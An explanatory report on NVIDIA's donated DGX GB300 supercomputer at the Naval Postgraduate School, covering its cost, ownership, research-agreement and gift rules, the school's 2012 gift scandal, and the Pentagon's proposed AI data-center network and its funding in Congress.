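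Fleet Numerical has to forecast whatever weather comes, on time, every day, whereas a researcher at NPS can choose one interesting storm, spend as long as necessary simulating it and start again if the program crashes. Before Fleet Numerical adopts a new system, the Naval Research Laboratory runs it on a full year of past weather and compares its errors with those of the existing system. A panel that includes independent members agrees on the measures in advance. An early version of the daily system that linked the atmosphere to the ocean did no better than the separate models, and the Navy did not put a daily version into service until 2024.

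Computing time is another constraint. All of Fleet Numerical's models have to fit into 15% of the capacity of the Navy's supercomputing center in Mississippi, and Metzger and colleagues say this limits how fine the models' grids and how complex their physics can be. The DGX GB300 does not add to that share, so a physics-based model that needed the whole machine in Monterey might take more computing time than Fleet Numerical has.

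AI models largely avoid this problem because most of the computing goes into training. The school could train a model on its own machine and give the finished parameters to Fleet Numerical, which would need only a few GPUs to run the model. Testing would also be faster. GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single chip, so a year of daily test forecasts would take about six hours.

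## Who paid for it, and under what rules?

NVIDIA donated the machine through the NPS Foundation. It is not public who now legally owns it or who pays for its power, staff and repairs, though the Navy probably covers most of those costs. One unconfirmed estimate values the system at about $15 million, which seems high for the compute rack alone.

### From NVIDIA to Monterey

The foundation is legally separate from the school and the Navy. The school says that the foundation provided the machine along with funding for research projects that need this much computing power and memory. The school has not disclosed the amount of funding or whether it came from NVIDIA.

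The Navy probably owns the machine. The foundation expected the Secretary of the Navy to accept it before delivery, which would make it government property. But the school names only the foundation as the recipient, and the foundation could have kept the title and let the school use the machine. Ownership matters because the owner decides when to upgrade or dispose of the hardware, and because the law on gifts to the military applies only to gifts the Navy accepts.

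Vertiv, DDN and VAST Data provided more than equipment. Vertiv, for example, planned the order of the installation work and helped test the system, according to NVIDIA. The school calls what the three companies provided "contributions", which doesn't make clear whether they donated, discounted or sold their equipment. It is also unclear who paid the contractor that upgraded the computer room.

At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an illustrative price for California, electricity for the compute components would cost $118,000 to $190,000 a year. The rest of the installation would add to that, and one full-time administrator could add a similar amount.

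### The $15 million estimate

The Next Web reported the figure of roughly $15 million without saying who estimated it, and noted that neither NVIDIA nor the school had confirmed it. The figure works out to about $208,000 per GPU.

NVIDIA does not publish a list price for the rack. In 2024, HSBC analysts estimated that a rack of the previous model would sell for about $3 million. The newer chips cost more, and prices may have changed in the two years since, but that would hardly explain a fivefold difference. The $15 million figure may include storage, cooling, building work and several years of software and technical support, or it may be wrong. Without a list of what the figure covers, any value from about $3 million to $15 million is plausible.

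The Air Force's $20 million Flyer supercomputer has 800 terabytes of memory, according to NextGen Defense. That is about 22 times as much as the DGX GB300 has. Flyer cost about $2.3 million per petaflop of 64-bit arithmetic, while the Monterey machine, at $15 million, would cost $65 million per petaflop, even counting its CPUs. That would make it a terrible purchase for traditional simulation, though it is probably much better value than Flyer for AI.

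### What the research agreement allows

The school's agreement with NVIDIA is one of more than 40 CRADAs it has with companies. Federal law (15 U.S.C. § 3710a) sets the rules for all of them. Both sides may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to a specified research effort. The company may also contribute money, but the school may not pay the company. A CRADA is not a purchasing contract, so the school would need a separate contract to buy anything from NVIDIA.

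A laboratory can accept equipment from its partner under a CRADA, so NVIDIA could probably have provided the machine that way. Neither side has explained why it went through the foundation instead. One possible reason is that equipment provided under a CRADA has to serve the research named in the agreement, but the school also wanted the machine for teaching and for work with other partners.

The rights to an invention made under the agreement depend on who made it:

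- If NVIDIA's employees make it alone, NVIDIA can keep the patent. The government normally gets a free license to use the invention for research and other government purposes.
- If a school employee makes it, alone or with NVIDIA, the school must give NVIDIA the option of an exclusive license in a field of use that the two have agreed in advance. The government can still use the invention anywhere in the world for free.

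Suppose a professor and an NVIDIA engineer invent a faster way to find mines in sonar images, and the agreed field is commercial seabed surveys. NVIDIA could take the exclusive license, and other survey companies would then need its permission to use the method. The Navy could use it on every ship without paying. In exceptional cases, such as an unmet public safety need, the government could require NVIDIA to license the method to others.

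These rules do not automatically cover all work on the machine. A thesis on supply routes with no connection to the joint research would probably fall outside them. For covered work, the school can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years and may not disclose NVIDIA's trade secrets.

The law also requires laboratory directors to give "special consideration" to small businesses when choosing partners, and it requires agencies to review their conflict-of-interest rules. Neither requirement prevents an agreement with NVIDIA, one of the world's most valuable companies.

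### How the Navy accepts a gift

The main law on gifts to the military is the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 2601*. It allows the Secretary of the Navy to accept property or money for the benefit of a school under the Secretary's authority. The Navy's own rules fill in the procedure. As the Naval Inspector General's *Senior Official Case 201103025* (2012) describes them, a gift went through these steps at the time:

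1. The donor offered the gift in writing and stated any conditions.
2. The school's military lawyer reviewed the offer and recommended whether to accept it.
3. An official with enough authority made the decision. The school's president could accept gifts worth up to $12,000, and the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, could accept up to $60,000. Anything larger had to go higher.
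4. The Navy took possession. It had to deposit money in the US Treasury, but could put equipment to use without further permission from Congress.

A supercomputer would be far above both limits, which fits the foundation's statement that the Secretary had to be the one to accept it. The Secretary must refuse a gift if using it would compromise the integrity, or the appearance of integrity, of a military program or of anyone involved in it.

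The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 4001.2J* (2009) classified any company that did business with the Navy, or wanted to, as a "prohibited source". The Navy could still accept a gift from such a company, but only after extra review. A charity that existed to support the Navy did not count as a prohibited source, so the rules warned against using foundations to pass on gifts that the Navy could not accept directly. The Navy replaced this instruction in 2018, so the details may have changed. There is no evidence that NVIDIA went through the foundation to avoid a review.

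Publicity is another concern. Navy Region Southwest's *Gifts*, which covers both the base and the school, tells staff that the Navy will normally decline an offer if accepting it would seem to endorse the donor or its products. At the launch, Huang signed the machine's outer panel while a Navy photographer took pictures, and the school's web page calls the product "among the most advanced computing systems in the world". Thanking a donor or describing a gift is not necessarily an endorsement, but it can be hard to tell the difference when the donor sells the same product to the military.

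A competed purchase works quite differently from either route:

| | CRADA | Gift | Competed purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Navy provides | Staff, facilities, equipment, but no money | Nothing in return | Money |
| Who chooses the equipment | The two partners | Mainly the donor | The Navy, after comparing bids |
| Main safeguard | Superiors can reject the agreement | The Secretary's review, later audits | Published requirements, protests by losing bidders |
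| If the equipment fails | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the donor's terms | The supplier has duties under the contract |

To buy a machine this way, the school would have had to write down what it needed, such as how much 64-bit arithmetic its weather researchers use. AMD and other companies could then have offered alternatives.

### The 2012 inquiry

The school has been in trouble over gifts from its foundation before. In November 2012 it lost its president, retired Vice Admiral Daniel Oliver, and its provost, Leonard Ferrari, after an investigation by the Naval Inspector General, the Navy's internal watchdog. Baldor (2012), in *Navy fires grad school president, citing mismanagement*, reported that Navy Secretary Ray Mabus had fired both men, but McKnight, in *Shake Up at Naval Postgraduate School*, reported on local radio that Oliver had resigned and Ferrari was on administrative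 leave.

The problems went well beyond gifts. The Naval Inspector General's *Command Inspection of Naval Postgraduate School* (2012) concluded that the school "chooses not to follow" Navy rules in most of its programs, because its leaders thought those rules incompatible with running a university. Senior academics exchanged e-mails about how to neutralize the school's legal office. Oliver had moved that office out of the main building, where the foundation occupied prime space, according to Monterey County Now. Naval Today's *USA* reported that the inspectors also found a strong curriculum and a solid commitment to academic integrity.

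In the separate investigation of Oliver, the Naval Inspector General found that the foundation had become involved in government hiring. Oliver let the foundation's executive director help interview candidates for a senior finance job at the school. When the preferred candidate turned down the government salary of $162,000, Oliver arranged for a contractor to employ that person at the school for $275,000.

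The foundation also paid some of the school's bills directly. Normally it gave money to the Navy, which put it into an official gift fund for the school. In 2009 the foundation set up a $50,000 account for recruiting and retaining faculty, and made payments from it whenever Oliver approved. The first was a $10,000 fee for a visiting Nobel laureate. At the time, the school could pay only $2,000 without higher approval. A foundation representative wrote in an e-mail about the account that "we write the checks (avoids some navy rules)".

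Oliver approved almost $48,000 in such payments, mostly for food, drink and entertainment. At Oliver's request, the foundation also bought patio furniture and a gas grill for the president's official residence. Oliver denied knowing that the foundation held the account, and the investigators concluded that this testimony was false. They did not uphold a complaint about wasteful travel, and federal prosecutors declined to charge anyone at the school.

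At $15 million, the DGX GB300 would be worth about 300 times as much as all the payments Oliver approved from the account. The investigators also described a gift much more like NVIDIA's, $250,000 worth of computer network hardware that a company donated to the school through the foundation between 2007 and 2011. The Navy formally accepted that gift, and the investigators did not judge whether it should have. They found no sign that the school or the foundation checked whether donors were prohibited sources, and recommended that both start doing so, advice that applies directly to a gift from NVIDIA.

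The Naval Academy in Maryland had similar problems. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *U.S. Naval Academy Officials Did Not Adhere to Contracting and Gift Policies* (2011) found that officials accepted gifts of goods and services without proper authorization and failed to record some of them.

After the 2012 findings, the investigators wanted the Secretary to suspend the school's power to accept gifts until it had new rules and trained staff. They also questioned whether the foundation should keep any relationship with the school. The relationship continued, and the Naval Inspector General's *Command Inspection of Naval Postgraduate School* (2016) reported that the two had signed a new agreement, that the foundation had a proper license for its space on the base, and that the school's lawyers used a checklist for each gift. The inspectors found that the relationship fully complied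 with the law. Their only concern about gifts was how to process checks in foreign currencies.

The inspectors were less satisfied with the school's handling of computers. The school had bought servers without a waiver that the Pentagon required, and it was slow to investigate missing or damaged property. The inspection shows that the school repaired its gift system after the scandal, but it is ten years old, so it cannot show how well that system handled NVIDIA's donation.

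### Is a free supercomputer a good deal?

The Naval Postgraduate School argues that working with private companies let it put an advanced machine into service quickly. The system went live nine months after NVIDIA announced the gift. Flyer seems to have taken far longer. It belongs to a round of purchases named TI-23 for the 2023 fiscal year, and the Air Force did not commission it until June 2026. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gift's speed, because Flyer is larger and serves users across the military, and because NVIDIA and the school had signed their research agreement almost a year before the announcement.

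The Navy also avoided spending millions of dollars on the hardware and months of staff time on a competition. But a donor decides what to give, and GPUs may not be what a school needs most. In 2016 the inspectors found that leaking roofs had disrupted research in three of the school's buildings. Those repairs had to compete with ships and aircraft for Navy money.

Access to NVIDIA's engineers may be worth almost as much as the hardware. A program that runs on one GPU may need substantial rewriting to use 72 efficiently, and few people know how to do this better than the engineers at the company that designed the GPUs. NVIDIA's Seth Camp had already worked on the school's cyclone simulation. Customers who buy the hardware can get such help too, usually for a fee. But NVIDIA's engineers are unlikely to recommend a competitor's chip.

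The Next Web made the clearest criticism of the gift, pointing out that the school trains "the customers who will one day write the requirements". Officers who have learned on NVIDIA hardware may later ask for it because they know it, even if NVIDIA didn't intend this. Much of the software for NVIDIA's GPUs uses CUDA, the company's own programming system, and moving a CUDA program to another maker's chips can take weeks.

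The gift is small relative to NVIDIA's sales, which were $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, or about $15 million every 35 minutes. One large military order could bring in many times the value of the donation.

Still, NVIDIA already dominates AI computing, and the same students would probably learn on its chips at a civilian university. Common AI software such as PyTorch also runs on AMD's chips, and a student who uses only PyTorch may hardly notice the difference. There is no evidence that the donation has affected any purchase. The school could reduce the risk by having students run the same program in Monterey and on the Navy's Blueback, which has AMD chips, and compare the results.

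The donation is harder for the public to scrutinize than a competed purchase, where people can usually find out the price and who lost the competition. The value of this gift is a guess, and its terms are not public. The law requires the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to audit gifts to the military periodically and report to Congress. But those audits happen after the Navy has accepted a gift, and the Comptroller General decides how often to do them.

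Running costs are a weak argument against the machine. If it is worth $15 million and stays useful for five years, the hardware is worth $3 million a year, and electricity for the compute components adds at most about 6%. If the machine is worth only $3 million, electricity could add over 30%, but it would still be a good bargain if researchers keep it busy.

The bigger expense may come when the machine wears out or becomes outdated. By then the school may have courses and research projects that depend on a system of this size, and it will need either another donation or money from the Navy's budget to replace it. NVIDIA would be well placed to supply the replacement, because the school's staff would already know its products and the school's software would already run on them. Martin reported in 2025, before the first rack arrived, that the school planned to expand its AI infrastructure.

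## How does it compare with the computing the Pentagon plans to build?

The DGX GB300 is about as big as the smallest kind of computing site in the Pentagon's plans. The department wants to build a network of government-owned AI data centers called the AI Arsenal. One of its national centers would draw at least 740 times as much power as the compute rack in Monterey. By early December 2026, Congress had shown little sign of funding the network, and the November elections had made funding less likely. In the meantime, the Pentagon is using commercial AI services and offering military land to private data center companies.

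### From "scattered clusters" to a network

The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the money would pay for data centers at several sites at once and for the first GPUs and supercomputers inside them. The buildings would be protected against attack and meet the government's security standard for handling sensitive intelligence.

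The Pentagon's budget documents describe a planned move away from "scattered clusters" of GPUs. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls the current practice of buying disconnected clusters one at a time "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". The machine in Monterey is such a cluster, since a donor chose it and one school manages it separately from the military's shared supercomputers.

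The case for sharing is partly statistical. Suppose ten organizations each need a full rack of GPUs one day in three, on unrelated days. If each had its own rack, the racks would sit idle two-thirds of the time. Six shared racks would be enough on 98% of days, and when demand is low, one organization could run a job too large for a single rack.

Sharing also has drawbacks. Users have to wait their turn, and one failure or attack can stop everybody's work. A school also has a reason to want a machine on campus, where its students can learn how to run one.

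### Portable, regional and national centers

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the plan to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) describes three sizes of center:

- National centers, of 100 megawatts (MW) or more, would train the largest models on classified data. They would stand next to power plants that the armed services plan to have on their bases.
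- Regional centers, of 10 MW or more, would adapt models to the needs of a particular command, for example to understand local dialects in intercepted communications.
- Portable units, of up to 1 MW, would analyze drone footage and sensor data near the fighting, even with no connection to the outside world. They would travel on trucks, trains and ships, and the smallest would fit in a backpack.

The table converts these sizes into the equivalent number of racks like the one in Monterey, at 135 kW each. The last column gives the time for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take the school's machine 44 years.

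| Site | Power | Racks | GPUs | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX GB300 at NPS | 0.135 MW | 1 | 72 | 44 years |
| Largest portable unit | 1 MW | 7 | 500 | 6 years |
| Smallest regional center | 10 MW | 74 | 5,300 | 7 months |
| Smallest national center | 100 MW | 740 | 53,000 | 3 weeks |

These figures overstate the larger sites' computing capacity. The calculation allots all the electricity to the racks, although cooling and other equipment might take a fifth of it. It also leaves out the efficiency lost when hundreds of racks work together, which is hard to avoid because the network between racks is much slower than NVLink.

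The DGX GB300 isn't portable, because it needs the building's water for cooling and its racks are anchored to the floor. But the power limit for the portable category is several times what the school's machine uses, and even Carpenter, the Army supercomputer in Mississippi, is only just above that limit.

Commercial sites are even larger. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceX operates in Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in the world. Musk said in 2025 that it would start with 550,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, which would fill about 7,600 racks. At 135 kW each, those racks would draw roughly 1,000 MW, ten times the minimum for one of the Pentagon's national centers.

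The AI Arsenal would not catch up with the industry even if Congress paid for all of it. Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy 500 to 600 MW, enough for about five national centers and little else. Protected buildings for secret work would presumably cost more. Stanley told the subcommittee that private companies had spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that the Pentagon should use this investment instead of trying to outspend them.

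### What the Pentagon rents now

Most military users of AI already rely on commercial models. GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, according to Stanley. Its users had set up over 60,000 AI agents, programs that do tasks with some independence, such as searching federal law for the rules on a subject.

The Pentagon has also made agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. NVIDIA, a donor to the Navy's graduate school, is therefore also a supplier to the department that runs it.

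Stanley considers computing power the main obstacle to further use. In DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, Stanley says that during the war with Iran, agents working with the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and command software, processed 894 million tokens a day.

That comes to about 10,300 tokens a second. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token needs about 80 billion operations per token, or 0.8 petaflops at that rate. This is less than a thousandth of the Monterey machine's 4-bit peak, so a single rack could have handled the work even at low efficiency.

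Future demand could be far higher, because Stanley wants to extend AI to more than three million people in the department. If agents processed a million tokens a day for each of them, the same model would need about 2,800 petaflops of useful computing. With racks running at 10% of peak speed, that would take 26 racks and 3.5 MW. A model five times the size would take 130 racks and about 18 MW. These rough figures leave out video analysis, sudden peaks in demand and separate computers for different levels of secrecy. Still, they suggest that answering questions and running agents would require regional centers at most. The argument for 100 MW sites rests mainly on training very large models.

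### Why officials want their own computers

One reason is physical security. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. A military that depends on ordinary commercial buildings has to expect enemies to target them. New government centers would also be targets, so the plan includes hardened sites and portable units that can be replaced quickly.

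Control of data is another reason. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* points out that commercial systems may be subject to foreign legal demands or may contain parts whose origins the Pentagon cannot fully check. With its own hardware, the department could decide who enters the building, which software runs and whose work takes priority in a crisis.

Even if the Pentagon owned the computing centers, it would still depend on AI companies for the best models and probably on NVIDIA for most of the chips. It could train its own models on classified data, but with a 100 MW center it would be competing with companies that have ten times the power at one site. Adapting commercial or open-weight models would usually make more sense, and regional centers could do that.

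Although the budget uses the word "sovereign," contractors would own and operate some of the planned facilities. Stanley said the Pentagon would use industry's existing capacity while it builds the national centers, because new infrastructure normally takes three to five years.

### $29.5 billion, $4.2 billion or $46 billion?

News reports have given very different figures for the Pentagon's AI computing request. They fit together, because the Department of War's total of $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" has three parts:

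| Amount | Who would spend it | Budget category |
|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Equipment |
| $4.2 billion | Defense Information Systems Agency | Equipment |
| $12.3 billion | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operations |

DefenseScoop reported $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal. The $4.2 billion in Defence Blog's report is a separate request for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computer network. The agency's $12.3 billion for operations could cover staff, electricity and rented computing, but the budget overview does not break it down.

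Some of the confusion comes from the name "sovereign AI arsenal." Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, uses it for the whole $46 billion, which it describes as an investment over several years. The $46 billion is nearly four-fifths of a $58.5 billion request for AI and for systems that link commanders across the armed services.

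Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) gives a fourth figure, $30.5 billion, for equipment under the Office of the Secretary of Defense. This is the sum of the $29.5 billion and $1 billion for a new investment fund in the same budget line.

### What Congress did with the request

All $46 billion is in the mandatory part of the defense budget request, which is riskier than the discretionary part. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding, which Congress decides each year, and $350 billion in mandatory funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The mandatory funding depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Ordinary spending bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans controlled both houses in 2026,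 so they could have passed the $350 billion without any Democratic votes.

Their own budget leaders were unenthusiastic. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators, who write the spending bills, doubted that another defense reconciliation bill would pass. By August, three of the four main defense committees had produced their bills, and none included the $350 billion. Forecast International reported that Republicans were working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but this was mainly for Iran war costs, such as replacing munitions.

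The fourth committee, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), published its version on November 16. It moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory requests into regular funding. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, highlights $40.6 billion for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and $3 billion for drones. If all four items came out of the $69 billion, about $10 billion is left for everything else. The bill might therefore pay for some AI infrastructure, but it could not cover all of the AI Arsenal.

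The options narrowed further in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire. A later reconciliation bill would need Democratic support. The AI Arsenal's best chance of funding is now probably a regular appropriation, where it would have to compete with ships, aircraft and missiles.

Senate appropriators had a broader objection to one-time money. When Congress is late with its spending bills, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds programs at about the previous year's level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that these resolutions do not extend programs funded through reconciliation. A data center would be especially vulnerable to a lapse in funding because it needs electricity, staff and new chips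 long after the first payment.

The committee also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. This weakens Stanley's argument that the AI Arsenal's main benefit is speed. The Pentagon may be able to order GPUs quickly, but it has not shown that it can spend tens of billions of dollars on secure buildings at the same pace.

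Congress has little else by which to judge the plan. Defence Blog noted that the $4.2 billion program had no earlier funding and no record of results. When DefenseScoop asked about the schedule and overall vision for the $29.5 billion, a Pentagon official cited the White House's AI Action Plan and said the whole government would benefit. Stanley promised Congress close cooperation and more details "in the coming months".

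A plan for hardware may also leave too little money for software. Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that commands pay for most AI software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and that the Iran war had drained those accounts. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software to the military, and acknowledges the commercial interest. The point is still reasonable, since new data centers do little for a command that cannot afford the programs to run on them.

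### Private data centers on military land

The armed services can lease out land to attract data centers without waiting for Congress to pay for them. The Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for a project at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In October 2025, the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases. Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army received 200 proposals after asking industry for ideas on data centers and other projects.

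In November 2026 the Army offered land on nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. A company could replace its chips several times in that period.

The Army wants electricity from these projects at least as much as computing. It prefers a power plant with a data center and will consider a power plant alone, but its notice rules out a "data center-only" proposal (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). For a base that draws 50 megawatts, that would take 16,800 megawatt-hours, far more than a developer would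 normally store in batteries. The project therefore needs its own generators and a secure supply of fuel.

Federal law generally requires a tenant on military land to pay at least the market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include building maintenance, electricity and other services connected with the activity on the site, so the Army could in principle accept computing time. But the owner of a private data center on a base could also rent all of its computing power to commercial customers, leaving none for the military.

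Lawmakers disagree about how closely to control these projects. In June, the House Armed Services Committee rejected a data center amendment (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). Later that month, House appropriators added to their defense bill a requirement to examine proposed data centers on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Raw Story, citing Politico, described further objections in July to the Pentagon's quiet progress with the leases (*'It's just not right'*, 2026).

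Another dispute concerns foreign parts. In July the House passed a defense policy bill that would ban certain circuit boards, chips and other components from private data centers on Pentagon land if the Pentagon considers their place of manufacture a security risk. The Army replied that the ban could endanger more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The Army's objection is somewhat at odds with one argument for government-owned AI computers, which is that they help the Pentagon avoid components it cannot trust.

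Public opposition could also slow construction. Cook cites an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Local governments usually have limited power over federal land, so opponents of a project on a base may have to turn to Congress or the courts.

On December 6, Political Wire's *Pentagon Eyes Army Bases for New Data Centers* (2026), quoting NewsNation, reported that the Pentagon was still considering the nine-base project. Companies have until January 18, 2027, after the new Congress takes office, to submit proposals.
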